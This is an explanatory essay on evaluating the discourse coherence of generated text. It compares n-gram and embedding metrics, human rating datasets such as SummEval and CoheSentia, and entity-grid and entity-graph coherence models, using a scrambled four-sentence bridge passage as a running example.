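# Measuring the discourse coherence of generated text

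## What makes a passage coherent, and why does word overlap miss it?

A passage has discourse coherence when its sentences are connected and ordered so that a reader can take them as one whole. Linguists have studied it since at least the 1970s, first in texts that people wrote and later in the output of programs such as summarisers, translation systems, chatbots and general-purpose language models. People who build or compare these programs want to know how coherent their output is. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also use automatic metrics, which are programs that take in a text and return a number.

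The generated text under evaluation is called the candidate. Reference-based metrics compare it with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task, while reference-free metrics score the candidate without one. The best-known reference-based metrics measure how many words the two texts share, or how close their words are in meaning. Such scores carry little information about coherence, as the four-sentence example below shows.

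> (a) The town closed its old bridge in March. (b) Engineers had found cracks in its main beam. (c) They replaced the beam over the summer. (d) The bridge reopened in October.

Here are the same sentences in the order a, d, c, b:

> The town closed its old bridge in March. The bridge reopened in October. They replaced the beam over the summer. Engineers had found cracks in its main beam.

Every sentence is still good English, and all the facts are still there. But "They" now refers to people who haven't been introduced, "the beam" appears before any beam has been mentioned, and the reason for the closure comes last, after the bridge has reopened.

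### Coherence and the qualities near it

Cohesion is the set of visible links between sentences. In *Cohesion in English* (1976), Michael Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan sorted these links into five kinds: reference (a pronoun that points back to a noun), substitution ("the new one" for "the new beam"), ellipsis (leaving out words the reader can supply), conjunction ("because", "however") and lexical cohesion (repeated or related words).

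Cohesion helps coherence but doesn't guarantee it. In the passage "The bridge closed in March. March has 31 days. Days grow longer until the summer. Summer is a popular time for weddings," each sentence repeats a word from the one before, but the sentences don't develop a common point. A passage can also be coherent without such links. "The bridge is shut. Take the ferry." has no pronoun, connective or repeated noun, but anyone who knows what bridges and ferries are for immediately infers the connection. A good part of coherence depends on what readers can infer, which is hard for a program to measure by counting features of the text.

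The wedding passage also shows why researchers distinguish local coherence, which is how well neighbouring sentences connect, from global coherence, which is how well a passage is organised as a whole. Its neighbouring sentences connect loosely, but the four share no overall point.

Coherence also differs from three other qualities that evaluators often ask about. Suppose the task is to summarise a newspaper article about the bridge.

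- Fluency is the quality of the English. "Town close old bridge in March. Engineers was find crack in main beam." has the right sentences in the right order and fails only on grammar.
- Factual consistency is agreement with the source. If the article gives October as the reopening date and the summary has November, the summary reads perfectly well and is wrong.
- Relevance is the choice of content. "The bridge has iron railings. The town painted them green decades ago, and most of the paint has since flaked off." may be true, fluent and coherent, and it is useless as a summary of the closure.

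The scrambled text is the corresponding example for coherence. Its sentences are fluent, its facts are correct and it has the right content, but the order is bad. It does not isolate coherence perfectly, because a hurried reader might conclude that the engineers found the cracks after the repair, a factual error that no single sentence contains.

Evaluators' definitions of coherence do not always help. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) collected the criteria that human raters apply in six text-generation tasks. One criterion for summaries, "structure and coherence", is circular because it requires a "well-organized and coherent body of information". Clear pronouns and a single focus are separate criteria, although a passage that lacked either one would be harder to understand as a whole. Raters' scores on the different criteria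 were mostly weakly or moderately correlated, so raters do seem to distinguish at least some of them.

### Attention and relations

Two linguistic theories describe more exactly what connects sentences. One of them, centering theory, explains local coherence. Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein (1995) introduce it in *Centering* with two versions of a story about John, who goes to his favourite music store to buy a piano. In the first, John is the subject of every later sentence, including the one in which he arrives as the store is closing. The second carries the same information, but two of its sentences start with the store ("It was closing just as John arrived"). Grosz and colleagues judge the first more coherent because it keeps attention on John, whereas the second switches between him and the store. They conjecture that the switching makes readers do more inference.

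The theory defines two kinds of center. The forward-looking centers of a sentence are the things it mentions that a later sentence might take up. They are ranked by prominence, which in English depends largely on grammar: the subject first, then objects, then everything else. Each sentence after the first also has one backward-looking center, which links it to what came before. For sentence *n*+1, this is the highest-ranked forward-looking center of sentence *n* that sentence *n*+1 mentions again. There are three possible transitions from one sentence to the next.

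- Continuation: the backward-looking center stays the same and is also the most prominent thing in the new sentence, so the sentence after that will probably concern it too.
- Retaining: the backward-looking center stays the same, but something else is now more prominent. Writers can use this to prepare a change of subject.
- Shifting: the backward-looking center changes.

Grosz and colleagues propose that, in coherent text, runs of continuation are preferable to runs of retaining, which are preferable to runs of shifting. Their pronoun rule adds that if a sentence uses a pronoun for anything from the previous sentence, it must also use one for the backward-looking center. Psychological experiments already supported the pronoun rule in 1995, but Grosz and colleagues acknowledged that there was no such evidence yet for the order of preference among transitions.

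In the bridge text, "its" in (b) refers to the bridge from (a), so the bridge is the backward-looking center of (b). The engineers are the subject of (b), and "They" in (c) refers to them, which is a shift. Sentence (d) then returns to the bridge, which (c) refers to only indirectly, by mentioning its beam. (Grosz and colleagues allow links looser than direct mention, but the exact definition depends on which theory of meaning one adopts.) So even the good version is far from a series of continuations. If one counts only the neighbouring pairs that mention something in common, the good order and the scrambled order score the same, at two pairs out of three. Scrambling disrupts the pronouns and the sequence of events, which this count doesn't measure.

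Rhetorical structure theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s during research on computer text generation, describes coherence through the relations between statements. An analyst cuts the text into small units, often single clauses, and labels how they relate. For example, one unit may give the cause of another, contrast with it, elaborate on it or supply its background. In many relations, one unit is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the other is a satellite that supports it. A reader can still follow the text to some extent without the satellites. The analyst then joins neighbouring units into larger and larger spans until a single tree covers the whole text, so the analysis covers global as well as local coherence.

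On this view (b) gives the cause of (a), (c) reports the repair, and (d) gives its result. No connective marks these relations, but the verb form "had found" signals the one step back in time, from the closure to the discovery of the cracks. In the scrambled order, the text goes from October back to the summer in the plain past tense, with no signal. The cause also comes three sentences after the closure it explains. Because the theory joins only neighbouring spans, an analyst can attach the cause to the repair but no longer directly to the closure.

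Researchers have never settled on one list of relations for the theory, and analysts who use it to draw trees for the same text often disagree. The Penn Discourse Treebank, a later and widely used collection of annotated text, omits these trees and labels relations from local context, mostly around individual connectives.

### What BLEU and ROUGE count

In both theories, coherence depends on which parts of a text are next to each other. The classic metrics for generated text use very little of that information. They count the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that the candidate and the reference share.

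ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, measures recall: how much of the reference turns up in the candidate. The formula, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is for one reference *x* and one candidate *y*

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_{g \in x} \min(\text{count}(g, y),\ \text{count}(g, x))}{\sum_{g \in x} \text{count}(g, x)}$$

where *g* runs over the distinct n-grams of the reference. The minimum stops a candidate from earning extra credit by repeating "the bridge" ten times.

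We can score the scramble with ROUGE, using the original bridge text as the reference and treating each text as one string of words without capitals or punctuation. Both contain the same 28 words, so ROUGE-1 is 28/28, or 1.0. The original has 27 pairs of adjacent words, and 24 of them lie inside a sentence, so reordering the sentences keeps them intact. The other three cross a sentence boundary ("March engineers", "beam they", "summer the"), and the scramble breaks all three. ROUGE-2 is therefore 24/27, or 0.89.

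Longer sentences make this worse. Reordering *m* sentences in a text of *N* words can break at most *m* − 1 of its *N* − 1 adjacent word pairs. In a passage of ten sentences with twenty words each, shuffling the sentences breaks at most 9 of 199 pairs, so ROUGE-2 cannot fall below 0.95.

BLEU, the most widely used metric in machine translation, instead measures precision, which is the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference. It typically computes this for runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and lowers the score of very short candidates. Longer runs capture more of the order. The scramble keeps 20 of 26 runs of three words and 16 of 25 runs of four, and its BLEU score is 0.81. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the reference. The scramble's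 ROUGE-L score is 17/28, or 0.61.

These numbers mean more next to a candidate that a reader would actually want:

> In March the council shut the ageing crossing after inspectors spotted cracks in a girder. Workers fitted a new one that summer, and traffic returned in October.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled original | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
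| Coherent rewording | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The scramble scores far higher on all four metrics. ROUGE-L is the most sensitive to order, but a common variant for multi-sentence summaries matches the texts sentence by sentence, so the scramble scores 1.0 again.

### Matching words by meaning

The rewording scores badly because word overlap doesn't match "crossing" with "bridge" or "girder" with "beam". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) was a response to that problem. It gives the example of a reference that reads "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing. The paper also criticizes BLEU for lowering the score only mildly when a candidate changes "A because B" to "B because A", especially when A and B are long.

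Their metric relies on BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "beam" in a text about bridges gets a different vector from "beam" in a text about lasers. BERTScore computes the cosine similarity between every token of the reference and every token of the candidate, a number that comes close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It then pairs each reference token with its most similar candidate token, wherever in the text that token stands, and averages:

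$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\ \max_{y_j \in y}\ \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

This is recall. Precision matches each token in the candidate to one in the reference, and the final score is usually the two combined as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

MoverScore does the matching differently. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, treat the words of one text as piles of earth and the words of the other as holes to fill. Each word has a weight, larger for rarer words, and moving weight from one word to another costs more the further apart their vectors are. The metric finds the cheapest way to move everything:

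$$\min_{F}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} F_{ij}$$

Here *C* holds the distances between candidate words and reference words, and *F* holds the amount of weight moved between them, which must account for the full weight of every word in both texts. A low total weighted distance means the candidate is close to the reference. BERTScore matches each word to the single most similar word in the other text, while MoverScore can map several related words onto one. Other versions move n-grams or whole sentences.

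Neither formula has a term for word position. If every word had one fixed vector regardless of context, each of the 28 words in the scramble would have an exact match in the original, so BERTScore would be 1 and the total distance the words must move would be 0. Word order can therefore affect the result only by changing the context that shapes each word's vector. Reordering whole sentences changes that context only slightly, because almost every word keeps its immediate neighbours, as "cracks" does between "found" and "in".

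Zhang and colleagues would object that BERT's training makes its vectors capture order and long-distance dependencies, and they report that BERTScore copes better than older metrics with sentence pairs built to fool them. That is a fair reason to expect some sensitivity, but how much has to be measured, and related evidence suggests it won't be a lot. *Out of Order* (2020) reports tests on BERT-type models with extra training to judge whether two questions mean the same. When the experimenters shuffled the words of one question in each pair, more than 83% of the models' correct answers stayed the same, even though shuffling words damages a text much more than shuffling sentences does. Those models gave yes-or-no answers, though, while BERTScore is a continuous number that can register a small change.

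Zhang and colleagues defined BERTScore on a pair of sentences and tested it on translations and image captions, which usually have no sentence order to get wrong. MoverScore's stated aim is "content matching". Zhao, Strube and Eger (2022), who propose their own coherence metric in *DiscoScore*, conclude that similarity metrics of this kind are not designed to measure coherence, and find that most of them agree poorly with human coherence ratings.

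### Stress tests from 2022

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in a controlled way and checked whether each metric's score fell. In the fluency and consistency tests, they applied the damage at several levels, and a metric passed if its score kept falling as the damage increased.

One kind of damage was swapping random pairs of sentences in news summaries of about three sentences, translated talks of about seven, and encyclopedia paragraphs of seven or eight. One of the encyclopedia paragraphs tells how a Norwegian criminal named Andersen joined the resistance in 1940, wrote a letter to a Nazi newspaper, went to prison and sabotaged interrogations from the prison hospital. After six swaps, the hospital comes before the arrest, and the German invasion that led to these events appears in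 the second-to-last sentence.

Two metrics failed. One was a variant of BARTScore that uses the probability a language model assigns to the reference given the candidate. The other was MAUVE, which compares whole collections of generated and human texts and failed in two of its three versions. BERTScore and MoverScore passed, so they do respond to sentence order, but a pass required only that the score fall by any amount. ROUGE-2 also passed, though He and colleagues describe its drop as very marginal and undesirable. A small drop is expected from a metric that counts matching word pairs.

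BERTScore did fail another test, in which the ends of news summaries were cut off. Its recall fell, as it should, but its precision rose, and the combined score did not fall. The paper tentatively suggests that different summaries of one article are most alike near the start, so cutting the end removes the words with the poorest matches. A user who looked only at the combined score would not notice that the summary had lost its ending.

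He and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from whether a metric passes or fails their tests. BLEU passed all their translation tests, but newer metrics agree better with human judgements of translations. A metric can detect errors added to a text and still rank real systems badly, or miss those errors and still rank the systems well. The researchers also acknowledge that their synthetic errors cover the errors of real systems poorly.

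The metrics in those tests rely on models from 2022 or earlier, but the weakness persists. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared collections of texts using general-purpose sentence vectors. Reordering the sentences increased the measured distance from human writing no more than harmless paraphrasing did.

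## How do people rate coherence, and can they separate it from other qualities?

Researchers test a coherence metric by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same texts. For this comparison to be useful, the raters need to agree with one another reasonably well and to rate coherence rather than their general impression of the text.

### The SummEval ratings

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) published ratings that researchers commonly use to test metrics for summaries. They drew 100 articles at random from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories with short summaries, and gathered the summaries that 16 neural systems had produced for them. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarisation, and the third had written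 a thesis on it. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Raters saw the source article next to a group of five summaries, one of which was the reference.

The instructions describe coherence as the collective quality of all the sentences. A summary "should build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information", not be a heap of related facts. This older wording, which Sai and colleagues also found, is circular, but it at least directs raters to how one sentence leads to the next.

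All 16 systems date from 2017 to 2019, and language models have long since surpassed them. Some of the mistakes in the data, such as the repetition in "was caught on camera camera camera", would be rare today. Researchers still use the ratings, for example in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). A good result on SummEval shows that a metric can rank these older systems, which probably differ in more obvious ways than current ones do.

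The experts also rated the references poorly for coherence. Their average was 3.26, lower than 12 of the 17 entries in the table of system averages. One of those entries is a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article, and it scored 4.16. Many of the references are bullet points run together into a paragraph, which explains the low score. This is a problem for reference-based metrics, because a summary can be close to such a reference without being coherent.

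Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed among the raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The crowd workers reached 0.49 and the experts only 0.41. The experts then reviewed the cases where one expert's score was far from the other two, and alpha rose to 0.71. They could see each other's scores in this second round, so the higher figure doesn't measure independent agreement. Even after this round, they disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

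The correlation between crowd workers' and experts' average scores for each summary was close to zero, although the first-round figures might suggest that crowd workers are as good as experts. One of the researchers' examples is a summary of a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. The summary begins with a tourist who recorded the incident and continues "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to be the one who fell. The summary doesn't mention the guard until the third sentence.

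| Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Crowd workers | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The experts distinguished the good English from the bad organisation and the factual errors. The crowd workers gave similar scores for all four qualities, both in this example and across the whole dataset. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that these raters formed one overall opinion of a summary and let it influence every score.

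### Real-world texts and generated stories

Agreement is also low for texts other than summaries. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (Lai and Tetreault, 2018) introduced GCDC, a corpus of everyday writing from four sources: answers on a Yahoo forum, Yelp reviews, Enron emails and emails from Hillary Clinton's office. Each source has 1,200 texts of 100 to 300 words. Three experts and five crowd workers rated the coherence of each text as low, medium or high. They were asked to ignore grammar and spelling, and to look for a text that is easy to understand, well organised and free of details that don't support the main point.

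Agreement among the experts was only fair in three of the groups and lower on the Yelp reviews, and agreement among the crowd workers was very low. The crowd workers rated about 40% of the texts as medium, roughly twice the experts' share. Lai and Tetreault think raters without much training choose the middle option because it feels safe, and they recommend experienced raters for future work.

They also trained models to predict the experts' labels. One model averages its sentence vectors, so it ignores sentence order. It labeled 53% to 58% of the texts correctly, depending on the group, while a model that reads the sentences in order labeled 53% to 60% correctly. Neither did much better than always guessing the most common label, except on the forum answers and the Enron emails. The small gap between the two models may mean that sentence order had little influence on these ratings, or only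 that the second model made poor use of it.

Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *COHESENTIA*, suspected that giving a whole paragraph a single coherence score is too hard for raters. They generated 500 short stories, averaging 6.5 sentences each, with three versions of the language model GPT-3, and corrected the grammar and punctuation by hand so that raters could concentrate on coherence. They trained seven crowd workers in two ways of rating, and at least two workers rated each story.

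In the holistic mode, the rater reads the whole story and scores it from 0 to 100. In the incremental mode, the rater sees one sentence at a time and decides whether it is coherent in itself and with what came before. If it isn't, the rater picks one or more reasons from a list. The list is based on three conditions for coherence that the linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed in 1980, plus an "other" option. The rater scores the story as a whole only after the last sentence.

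- Cohesion: the sentence makes no sense, mentions something the story hasn't introduced, or has no sensible relation to the earlier sentences. This is broader than cohesion in the usual sense of visible links.
- Consistency: the sentence contradicts an earlier one, or contradicts what the rater knows about the world.
- Relevance: the sentence has nothing to do with the title or with the story so far.

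A rater who worked through the scrambled bridge text this way would probably mark its third sentence, "They replaced the beam over the summer", as a cohesion problem.

Agreement was higher in the incremental mode on every measure. The table below compares it with agreement in the other two datasets. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than between the raters.

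| Ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, crowd workers | 0.49 | – |
| SummEval, experts, first round | 0.41 | – |
| SummEval, experts, second round | 0.71 | – |
| GCDC, crowd workers | – | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| GCDC, experts | – | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| CoheSentia, holistic | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| CoheSentia, incremental | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. SummEval's alpha covers all four qualities together, and both measures tend to rise when the texts differ a lot in quality. The two CoheSentia rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same stories.

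Maimon and Tsarfaty attribute the gain to more careful reading, but raters who have just gone through the same checklist may also agree because they are all summarising a similar tally. The more reasons for incoherence a rater had picked, the lower the final score, with a correlation of -0.89. Agreement of this kind makes the score more reliable, but it doesn't show that the score is closer to what an ordinary reader experiences. Weak stories also tended to get higher scores in the incremental mode. Someone who is shown a story one sentence at a time cannot see its overall plan until the end, so I expect the method to favour local coherence over global coherence.

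Problems of cohesion were the most common of these reasons, and their number had a correlation of -0.81 with the final score, against -0.63 for problems of consistency and -0.44 for problems of relevance. Maimon and Tsarfaty conclude that raters pay more attention to form than to content. However, a rare problem can correlate weakly with the scores even if each instance lowers the score a lot, and the paper reports that one irrelevant sentence lowers the score more than one sentence with a cohesion problem. Raters agreed least on relevance, perhaps because readers differ in the connections they are willing to imagine.

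Both corpora, GCDC and CoheSentia, are still in use, for example in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025). *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) discusses recent tests of this kind and objects that every new example needs costly human work. Few newer ratings concern the coherence of ordinary passages. For *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), people rated human-written and machine-written Hindi texts for coherence, fluency and factuality. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated 80 single sentences. Their intraclass correlation was 0.86 for coherence and 0.95 for how positive or negative the sentence was. The raters again agreed less on coherence, even though they had no links between sentences to judge.

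A third recent case is *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), in which people rated texts where language models reasoned about moral questions. Some texts kept to one ethical framework and others switched between several. The rating form listed consistency of framework as its first criterion, yet the average ratings for the three categories of text were 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2. Either the readers didn't notice the switching or it didn't bother them, so listing a criterion on the form evidently doesn't guarantee that raters will apply it.

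### Is coherence a separate quality?

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "coherence" to mean different things. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz et al., 2020) examined 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019 that included a human evaluation. The papers used 204 names for the qualities they evaluated, which the review reduced to 71 distinct criteria. "Coherence" corresponded to eight different criteria or combinations of them. Some papers used it to mean that the information came in the right order, others that the content suited the situation, and others fluency together with grammar. Just over half the papers defined none of their criteria.

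The figure of eight is rough because Howcroft and colleagues had low agreement on which criterion a paper had really evaluated, with an alpha of at most 0.25 in the last test of their method. They attribute this partly to how little the papers explain, which supports their complaint.

Many papers still leave out details of how they ran their human evaluations. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. Nearly all of the papers named the qualities being evaluated, but only about half described the guidelines for raters, and 46% reported how well the raters agreed.

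Whether coherence is separate from relevance depends partly on how the rating instructions define them. An unnecessary detail counts against coherence in GCDC, but against relevance under SummEval's instructions. In CoheSentia, relevance to the story is a component of coherence. In other summary datasets, raters judge either whether the sentences "fit together and sound naturally" or how coherent the summary is on its own (*Themis*, 2024, lists the wordings).

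The ratings give some reason to doubt that coherence is a separate quality. Zhao and colleagues found that when one averages the ratings for each system, coherence mostly correlates strongly with the other qualities on both SummEval and Newsroom, another set of rated summaries. In the published SummEval averages for 17 systems, coherence has a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with relevance, 0.61 with fluency and 0.49 with consistency, where 1 would mean that the two sets of averages lie exactly on a rising straight line.

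These figures depend heavily on which systems are included. One system, Improve-abs, has the lowest average on all four qualities. Without it, the correlation of coherence with fluency falls to 0.41 and with consistency to 0.22, but the correlation with relevance falls only to 0.80.

Several systems also have very uneven scores:

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
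| NEUSUM | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| BanditSum | 3.28 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| GPT-2 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

NEUSUM and BanditSum copy whole sentences from the article. These sentences are almost always grammatical and true to the source, but one taken from the middle of the article may not follow from the sentence before it in the summary. GPT-2, used here without training for the task, shows the opposite pattern, ranking seventh of 17 for coherence and second from last for everything else.

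In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) had crowd workers rate seven systems' summaries of 60 articles, with three raters for each summary. For coherence, the raters judged whether the phrases and sentences "fit together and make sense collectively". TextRank, which copies whole sentences, averaged 3.86 for coherence, while Pointer-S, which mixes copied words with new ones, averaged 3.56. Pointer-S scored higher on informativeness (3.77 against 3.61) and on relevance, so the raters did distinguish coherence from the choice of content. But they hardly distinguished it from fluency, for which TextRank averaged 3.87 and Pointer-S 3.56.

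Coherence can correlate strongly with another quality and still be distinct from it. The scores may rise together because more capable systems do better on both, or because raters let a general impression affect every score, as the SummEval crowd workers seem to have done. In both cases, the correlation is specific to the systems and raters studied. A text that is good in one respect and bad in the other is enough to show that the two qualities differ. The scrambled bridge text is one example, and the palace guard text is another, going by the experts' scores.

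I think the evidence suggests that careful raters can separate coherence from fluency and from factual consistency, at least when a text is clearly better in one respect than in another. Coherence is less clearly separate from relevance, both in the definitions and in the SummEval averages. People do distinguish the four SummEval qualities more than language-model judges do. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5's scores for the four qualities were more strongly correlated than human scores.

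### Comparing a metric with the ratings

Most studies of coherence metrics report a rank correlation, which asks whether the metric and the people put things in the same order. Kendall's tau does this by going through every pair. With *n* items and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose four systems, A to D, each summarise two articles. People rate the summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them from 0 to 1.

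| System | People, article 1 | People, article 2 | People, average | Metric, article 1 | Metric, article 2 | Metric, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The system-level correlation compares the two columns of averages. People rank the systems A, B, C, D, and the metric ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, only B and C are in a different order, so tau is (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67, which makes the metric look useful.

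The text-level correlation compares the scores of individual summaries. On article 1, people rank the summaries A, C, B, D and the metric ranks them B, D, A, C. The two rankings agree on only two pairs, A with C and B with D, so tau is (2 - 4)/6, or -0.33. Tau is also -0.33 on article 2, so the average over the two articles is -0.33. On each article, the metric gives its highest scores to the two summaries that people ranked lowest. These errors go in opposite directions on the two articles, so they largely cancel out in the averaged scores.

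The example is extreme, but its cause is common. Averaging over 100 articles removes much of the random error in a metric's scores, so the metric can rank systems well while being a poor guide to any single text. Averaging also reduces the effect of random error in the ratings. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues in which inconsistent raters had little effect on the ranking of systems but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable. If raters disagree as much as those in GCDC, even a perfect metric would have a disappointing correlation with their ratings of individual texts.

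System-level results are also limited because they rest on few data points. If a metric swaps two neighbouring systems in its ranking, tau changes by 0.33 with four systems, by about 0.10 with the seven in Newsroom and by 0.015 with the 17 in SummEval. A difference of 0.10 between two metrics on Newsroom may therefore result from the order of a single pair of systems.

On SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues compared how automatic metrics and expert coherence ratings ranked systems. Kendall's tau was 0.25 for ROUGE-1, 0.21 for BERTScore, 0.19 for MoverScore and 0.07 for ROUGE-L. If there are no ties, 0.25 means that ROUGE-1 put 85 of the 136 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts and 51 in the opposite order. Most of the metrics correlated less with coherence than with any other quality. ROUGE-3, for instance, had a tau of 0.71 for consistency and 0.22 for coherence.

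A developer who wants to know which of two systems writes more coherently needs a good system-level correlation, while someone who wants to filter out incoherent answers one at a time needs a good text-level correlation. Studies calculate text-level correlation in different ways. Some calculate it separately for each article, as above, some pool all the texts, and some compare only texts by the same system (intra-system correlation).

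## How can coherence be scored by tracking what the sentences mention?

A simple way to score coherence is to check whether sentences keep mentioning the same things. Centering theory gives a reason to expect this to work, because it ties local coherence to how a text shifts the reader's attention between entities. Metrics based on this idea differ in what counts as a repeat mention and in whether the position of a mention affects the score.

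### The entity grid

In *Modeling Local Coherence*, Barzilay and Lapata (2008) turn a text into a table called the entity grid. Each row is a sentence, and each column is an entity, meaning a person or thing that the text mentions. A cell holds S if the entity is the subject of that sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, identifies the roles.

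In the simplest version, two mentions belong to the same entity only if they use the same noun. The bridge text then gives this grid:

| | town | bridge | March | engineers | cracks | beam | summer | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | S | O | X | – | – | – | – | – |
| (b) | – | – | – | S | O | X | – | – |
| (c) | – | – | – | – | – | O | X | – |
| (d) | – | S | – | – | – | – | – | X |

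The next step is to read down each column and list its transitions, which are the pairs of neighbouring cells. The "bridge" column contains O–, –– and –S. The eight columns have three transitions each, or 24 in total. Two of these are S– (for the town and the engineers), so the probability of S– is 2/24, or 0.08. The four symbols allow 16 possible transitions, and their probabilities describe the text. Barzilay and Lapata also used transitions that span three sentences, and in some versions they counted frequently mentioned entities separately.

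In the original order, the beam's transition from X to O is the only one in which an entity appears in two consecutive sentences. The scrambled order (a, d, c, b) has two such transitions, because it also puts the two mentions of the bridge in adjacent sentences. A hand-written rule that rewarded these transitions would score the scrambled order higher.

Barzilay and Lapata instead let a learning algorithm, a ranking support vector machine, set the weights. Its training data are pairs of texts, each an original article and a copy with the sentences shuffled. If Φ(*x*) is the list of transition probabilities for text *x*, the algorithm looks for a list of weights *w* such that

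$$w \cdot \Phi(\text{original}) > w \cdot \Phi(\text{shuffled})$$

for as many pairs as possible. The score of a new text is then *w* · Φ(*x*).

The full model scored the original higher in 87.2% of new pairs for news reports about earthquakes and 90.4% for official reports on aviation accidents, where guessing would give 50%. The simplest version, which ignores pronouns, grammatical roles and frequency, was only a few points lower, at 81.4% and 86.0%. An older measure, the average similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences, did about as well as the simplest version (81.0% and 87.3%).

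The weights also depend on the kind of text. A model trained on the earthquake reports got only 67.0% on the accident reports, and one trained on the accident reports got 69.7% on the earthquake reports. Barzilay and Lapata conclude that the transitions reflect style and genre as well as coherence. Later researchers extended the grid. Elsner and Charniak, in *Extending the Entity Grid with Entity-Specific Features*, added information that separates important entities from unimportant ones, and improved the best result on *Wall Street Journal* articles by 6%.

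### The entity graph

Guinaudeau and Strube (2013), in *Graph-based Local Coherence Modeling*, do without training. They treat each sentence as a point in a graph and draw an edge between any two sentences that share a noun, even if the sentences are far apart. An edge between sentences *i* and *j*, with *i* before *j*, has the weight 1/(*j* − *i*), so distant links count for less. The score is the average outgoing weight per sentence:

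$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} \frac{e_{ij}}{j-i}$$

where *N* is the number of sentences and *e*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the two sentences share a noun and 0 otherwise.

The original bridge text has two edges. Sentences (b) and (c) share "beam" at distance 1, and (a) and (d) share "bridge" at distance 3, so the score is (1 + 1/3)/4, or 0.33. In the scramble both pairs are adjacent, so the score is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50. The worse text scores higher because it puts the closing and the reopening of the bridge side by side. The original separates them with both the reason for the closure and the repair itself, which the reader needs there.

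Resolving the pronouns, a task called coreference resolution, adds two edges. "Its" in (b) refers to the bridge, which connects (b) to (a) and to (d). "They" in (c) refers to the engineers, but (b) and (c) already share the beam, so it adds no edge. The original now scores (1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2)/4, or 0.71. If the scramble keeps the same pronoun links, its four edges have the same set of distances, so it also scores 0.71. A program that had to resolve the pronouns from the scramble alone might fail to link "its" to the bridge. The scramble would then score 0.50, lower than the original, but only because of the program's mistake.

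Guinaudeau and Strube also tried a version that weights each entity by its grammatical role in a sentence (3 for a subject, 2 for an object, 1 for anything else). For each entity that two sentences share, it multiplies the two weights. It then adds up these products and divides the sum by the distance between the sentences.

| Version | Original | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Same noun, distance ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
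| Same noun | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pronouns resolved | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Same noun, with roles | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Pronouns resolved, with roles | 4.13 | 4.79 |

None of the versions prefers the original.
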